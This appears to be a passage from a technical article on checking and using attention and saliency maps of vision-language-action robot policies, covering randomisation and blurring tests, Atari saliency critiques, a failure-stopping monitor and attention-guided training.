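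Attention among image tokens has the weakest support. It did worst in every comparison by Xu and colleagues, although they approximated it from the language model's input. Attention from the prompt was a better guide to which tokens could be removed in OpenVLA-OFT, but it had little or no advantage over attention from all tokens in CogACT and OpenVLA.

Attention from the action looks more promising, since adding it to attention from the context helped in OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT and π0. It reveals less about where visual information comes from in OpenVLA than in π0.5, because part of that information reaches OpenVLA's actions through the prompt. In π0.5 the direct route from image to action is essential, which shows that the image tokens matter as a group, but not that the most attended patches matter more than the others. The most attended patch was often on the background.

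Neither the knockouts nor the pruning experiments tested token norms. Ranking tokens by norm requires no attention weights, so adding it to a pruning comparison would take little extra work.

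## How can such a map be checked, and what can it be used for?

An engineer can check a map of her own policy in several ways before trusting it. Most of these checks compare the policy's commands on two versions of an input, with the action expert starting from the same noise both times.

### Changing the instruction on a fixed image

An engineer can check a map by running the policy on one image with two different instructions and comparing both the commands and the maps. If only the commands change, the map can't be faithful to both movements. Maps from SigLIP always fail this way because the instruction enters the policy after SigLIP. If only the map changes, it depends on the wording more than the movement does.

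If neither changes, the result is weak evidence about the map, since the policy may not have responded to the new wording. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) altered LIBERO instructions in five ways and measured the effects inside the parts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 (a VLA from NVIDIA) that generate actions. Both models reacted little to synonyms, more general words, or the name of an object that was not in the scene. They reacted strongly to an empty instruction and especially to a reversed direction, such as "right" for "left". Comparing "the left cup" with "the right cup" is therefore a better check than comparing "the cup" with "the banana".

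### Randomising the weights

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed checking saliency maps of image classifiers by replacing the network's trained weights with random numbers and drawing the map again. If the map barely changes, it can't show what the network learned. It may just trace edges in the image, which often look like objects to a person.

In π0.5, the engineer can randomise one part at a time. Randomising the action expert would make the robot's movements meaningless, but it wouldn't change either of the baseline maps that Zhang and colleagues used, since both come from SigLIP. A map of the action tokens' attention should change.

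She could also randomise SigLIP's blocks while keeping its position embeddings. If the same cells stayed bright, the cause would probably be the unusually long position embeddings that Larchenko and colleagues found. These checks are only a minimum requirement, because a wrong map can also change when the weights do.

### Maps that ignore the image

A useful map should do better than a random one. This comparison would help in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (Makowski, Gode and colleagues, 2026), which studied four models that navigate through buildings by following instructions. The study compared ISS with integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients as a corrupted input gradually changes into the original. At 200 decision points, the researchers marked the image regions that a person would consider important. The table gives the share of each map's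 highest-scoring pixels that lay in these regions, as a range over the four models.

| Pixels included | ISS | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 0.48–0.66 | 0.42–0.52 |
| Top 10% | 0.42–0.55 | 0.42–0.46 |
| Top 30% | 0.37–0.44 | 0.40–0.41 |
| Top 50% | 0.34–0.40 | 0.37–0.40 |

As with the nuisance ratio, a random map's score would on average equal the fraction of the image that the marked regions cover. Makowski and colleagues do not report that fraction, so we can't tell how far above chance these scores are.

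The scores also measure agreement with people, so ISS's lead in the first row shows that its maps were more plausible there, not that they were more faithful. Makowski and colleagues conclude that the models are about as sensitive to irrelevant cues as to relevant ones, but this follows only if the maps are faithful.

A map that is brighter towards the centre is a harder control to beat, because the way ahead is often in the middle of a navigation image. For a robot arm, the average map over many other trials would be harder still. The gripper's fingers appear in nearly the same part of every wrist image, so the average map would highlight them without using the current image. If the current map predicts the effects of altering patches no better than this average does, it adds no information about the current scene.

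### Blurring the top and the bottom of the ranking

The most direct check alters the patches that the map ranks highest and lowest:

1. Rank the 256 patches of one camera image by their scores.
2. Blur the top 26, about 10%, and measure how far the commands move.
3. Do the same with the bottom 26 and with several random sets of 26.
4. Repeat this on many images and compare the averages.

If blurring the top-ranked patches changes the robot's commands no more than blurring random ones, the ranking has failed. If blurring the bottom-ranked patches changes the commands more than blurring the top-ranked ones, the map is misleading.

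A map can also score well simply because it ranks textured patches above blank ones, since blurring a blank patch of wall changes almost no pixels. The engineer can measure this effect by also testing a map that ranks patches by contrast alone. For a fair comparison with ISS, she should also alter patches in some way other than blurring, such as pasting in the same region from another frame.

### A tunnel in Breakout

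Blurring patches of an image, like any other edit, can change the policy's commands just because the result is unlike the images it was trained on. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, raise this objection to saliency maps of agents that play Atari games. They point out that the altered images don't correspond to any state of the game, so the network's output may not be well-defined for them. They instead changed the state of the game and had it render a new image. In a robot simulator, the equivalent is to move the cup or repaint the wall and render the scene again.

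Atrey and colleagues ran one of their tests on Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against rows of bricks. The map was bright on a gap in the bricks, which seemed to confirm a popular idea that agents learn to aim at such gaps. If that explained the brightness, the gap should have stayed about as bright when they moved the bricks sideways. It was dimmer when they moved the bricks to the left and brighter when they moved them to the right, so its brightness depended on its position. The agent might still have learned to aim at gaps in certain places, but the original map couldn't have shown that it was limited to those places.

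In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the map highlighted the displayed score. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed number in four ways. The agent earned fewer points, by amounts that varied with the change, while the maps stayed nearly the same. The maps correctly showed that the agent depended on the score, but not which changes would do the most harm.

They had also noticed while watching Amidar that enemies close to the player seemed brighter, but when they measured this, distance and brightness had almost no relationship. An engineer who watches a few robot videos overlaid with a heat map could make the same mistake.

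These tests support the advice of Atrey and colleagues to use saliency maps to explore hypotheses and experiments to confirm them. They collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence, and only three of the claims had further experimental support. None of the nine claims based on attention maps had any.

They recommend writing each claim so that an experiment could refute it, by naming what is bright, what the agent has supposedly learned, and what it will do as a result. For the robot, a claim might be: "The stain on the wall is bright because the policy uses it to locate the cup, so the gripper will miss if the stain moves." The engineer can then move the stain and see whether the gripper misses.

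### Other maps and their costs

Before ISS, Greydanus and colleagues made perturbation maps by blurring one small region of an Atari screen at a time and measuring how much the agent's output changed. Blurring single regions avoids the shared part in ISS scores but can miss redundant regions.

A map's name doesn't always reveal how it was made. The LIBERO benchmark paper presents blur-based maps of its policies as "attention" maps, although they contain no attention weights. They measure the change in the image encoder's output, which is one step removed from the robot's commands.

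Gradient-weighted attention (each attention weight multiplied by its gradient) did much better than raw attention in the faithfulness violation test, but it needs a single output to compute the gradient from. A robot policy has many outputs, so the engineer must first reduce them to one number. The squared distance from ISS won't work, because

∇‖π(V) − a*‖² = 2 Jᵀ (π(V) − a*) = 0

on the original image V, where the commands π(V) equal a* (J holds the gradients of the individual commands). She could use one joint angle or the gripper command instead, and would get a different map for each.

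The table below compares the computation for one moment in a trial. A backward run computes gradients and usually takes longer than a forward run.

| Method | Runs of the policy |
|---|---|
| Attention from the action tokens | 1 forward |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients with 20 steps | about 20 forward, 20 backward |
| ISS with 100 masks | 101 forward |
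| Blurring every block of 2 × 2 patches in three cameras | 193 forward |

At the speed Zhang and colleagues measured for ISS, the last method would take about ten seconds per moment.

### When gradients miss a large effect

Gradient methods are fast because they predict the effect of a change without making it. Wulff and Cangelosi tested such a prediction in robot policies. They first ran each policy with the original instruction and with an altered one. In activation patching, they then repeated the altered run with the output of one layer's attention replaced by its value from the original run, and measured how the prediction error changed. This takes an extra run for every location. Attribution patching estimates the same effect for all locations from two forward runs and one backward run:

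effect ≈ (a_original − a_altered) · ∇M

where a is the internal vector, M is the prediction error, and the gradient comes from the altered run.

The estimate assumes that the error changes linearly between the two values of a. Suppose a is a single number that changes from 0 to 3, and M stays at 0 until a reaches 1, then rises with a slope of 1. The real effect is 2, but the gradient at 0 is 0, so the estimated effect is also 0. Integrated gradients would detect the slope because it takes gradients at points between 0 and 3.

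The estimated and measured effects had a correlation of 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 for π0.5. Instructions with reversed directions produced some of the worst errors in π0.5. In several layers, the estimate was close to zero while the measured effect was strongly negative. Leaving out these instructions raised the correlation only to 0.097, so they don't fully explain the low correlation.

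Wulff and Cangelosi patched layers of the part that generates actions, so their results don't directly show how well gradients rank image patches. The results are still a good reason to check any gradient-based map of π0.5 against the effects of real alterations on a sample of images.

### Stopping a robot before it fails

Attention can be useful for monitoring even if nobody has established that it explains the movement. Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *OGAM*, use gradient-weighted attention to stop a robot when a trial starts to go wrong:

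1. Each time the policy computes new actions, scale the attention over the image patches to add up to 1.
2. Calculate each object's share, s_o = Σ_p a_p c_po, where a_p is the attention on patch p, and c_po is the fraction of the patch that object o covers.
3. Reduce the shares to four numbers: the objects named in the instruction, the strongest competitor among the other objects, the rest of the objects, and the gripper.
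4. Compare the course of these numbers with that of a successful trial. The comparison can stretch time, so that a slow trial can match a fast one.
5. Stop the robot if the mismatch stays above a threshold for three seconds. The threshold comes from successful trials only, with a target of stopping 5% of them by mistake.

For "put the bowl on the plate", the bowl and plate count as named objects, and the stove could be the strongest competitor.

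They tested the monitor in simulation on the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks, using 130 reworded instructions for each of four policies. It stopped 87% to 100% of the failed trials and 3% to 5% of the successful ones. The median stop came 5 to 12 seconds into a 20-second trial. The table compares the share of failures the monitor stopped with the shares stopped using two simpler signals under the same stopping rule.

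| Policy | Failed trials | Full monitor | Robot's actions only | Attention on named objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 67 | 87% | 72% | 51% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 15 | 87% | 80% | 53% |
| UniVLA | 25 | 96% | 100% | 40% |
| π0.5 | 11 | 100% | 100% | 82% |

How much attention the named objects receive is the most intuitive signal, but it was the weakest for every policy. The monitor worked much better when it also tracked the other objects and the gripper over time. A monitor that used only the robot's actions, and no attention scores, did nearly as well as the full monitor. The full monitor's advantage comes almost entirely from OpenVLA, where it caught about ten more failures, while for OpenVLA-OFT the difference was one trial.

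Darwish and colleagues didn't test attention without the gradients, so we can't tell how much the weighting helped. All the trials also began from fixed object positions, which makes it easier to match a new trial to an old one. The monitor also requires the objects' locations, but replacing the simulator's object outlines with those from a segmentation model lowered performance by at most five percentage points.

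### Predicting a failure and explaining it

The monitor's success doesn't show that misplaced attention caused the failures. Suppose a reworded instruction leads the policy to send the gripper to the stove by mistake. Attention may follow the gripper, so attention on the stove would be a symptom of the mistake. That attention would still be a good reason to stop the robot. The strong results from monitoring the robot's actions alone fit this account.

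A policy can also fail while its attention is normal. Darwish and colleagues report that in most of the failures the monitor did not detect, the policy attended to the right object but the robot missed it. A map of such a trial would highlight the cup while the gripper closed next to it.

To explain a failure, an engineer has to change the suspected cause. She could remove the stove from the scene and see whether the robot picks up the bowl. If it still heads for where the stove was, the stove's appearance probably didn't draw it there.

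### Training attention with interventions

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ActGaze*, used interventions to change where a policy attends. They first trained π0.5 on four tasks that require great precision, such as inserting a hose and plugging in a connector. They then froze the policy, blurred blocks of four patches and calculated

r(S) = L(image with S blurred) − L(image)

where S is the blurred region, and L is the policy's error in predicting the demonstrated action. They kept the noise the same in both terms. A small additional network, the gaze head, learned to predict from the unaltered image which regions would have a large r. Finally, they trained the policy further, with a penalty when its action-to-image attention differed from the gaze head's prediction.

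The share of attention on regions that people had marked as relevant rose from 16.3% to 35.7%. On a real robot, success rose from 154 to 183 of 200 trials (77.0% to 91.5%). When Zhu and colleagues trained the gaze head without interventions, its predictions became nearly uniform. A policy trained to match them succeeded in only 37.5% of trials on two of the tasks, compared with 92.5% for the full method. Success therefore depended heavily on what the attention was trained to match. This suggests that attention affects the movement in this policy, although the training could also have changed other parts of the computation.

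The method could also strengthen a shortcut. If the policy relied on a stain, blurring the stain would increase the policy's error, so the gaze head would learn to highlight it and the policy would then learn to attend to it even more. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that biases in the initial policy can persist. They also describe the scores as estimates of relevance rather than strong causal effects, because a blurred image differs from the training data.

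In a small robustness test on one task, the new policy succeeded in 15 of 20 trials with extra clutter, compared with 13 for the original. Under altered lighting, both succeeded in 11. The new policy was clearly more precise, but these results do not clearly show that it depended less on irrelevant features.

### What to report with a map

*SLIM-0.5B* (2026) makes more modest use of attention maps, comparing those of a small robot policy called SLIM with those of a version that skipped the first stage of training. In the published examples, SLIM's attention follows the gripper and the object more closely. The appendix describes the maps as "a qualitative diagnostic rather than a causal attribution", but the main text concludes from them and a comparison of success rates that the first stage changes which visual evidence the policy uses. The success rates show that the stage helps, but neither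 they nor the maps show which evidence the policy uses.

The description of the maps in *SLIM-0.5B* is more complete than most, and it still leaves some questions open. A reader who wants to reproduce or interpret an attention map needs to know:

- **The module and layer.** SLIM's maps come from layer 15 of the main transformer, which has 16 layers. This is the last layer if the numbering starts at 0 and the second-to-last if it starts at 1.
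- **The queries and how they were combined.** SLIM's maps show the highest weight that any action token gives a patch, which preserves a strong signal from a single token that an average would dilute. For a flow-matching policy, the description should also name the round, which is missing here.
- **The treatment of attention heads.** An average, a maximum and a single chosen head can produce very different maps. *SLIM-0.5B* doesn't state which it used.
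- **The normalisation and colour scale.** The reader needs to know whether the weights add up to 1 over the image or over all tokens, and whether the maps share a scale. This is also missing.
- **The choice of frames.** *SLIM-0.5B* shows two matched examples, each at three stages of the task, and calls them representative without giving a rule for selecting them. Choosing trials at random before drawing any maps would prevent researchers from picking the most attractive ones.

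A caption for an attention map of π0.5 could read: "Action expert, layer 12 of 18 (counting from 1), mean over all heads and the first eight action tokens, last of ten rounds, weights rescaled to sum to 1 over the three camera images, same colour scale throughout, first frame of each of six randomly chosen trials." A caption for a token-norm map would state exactly where the norm was measured instead of listing queries and heads.
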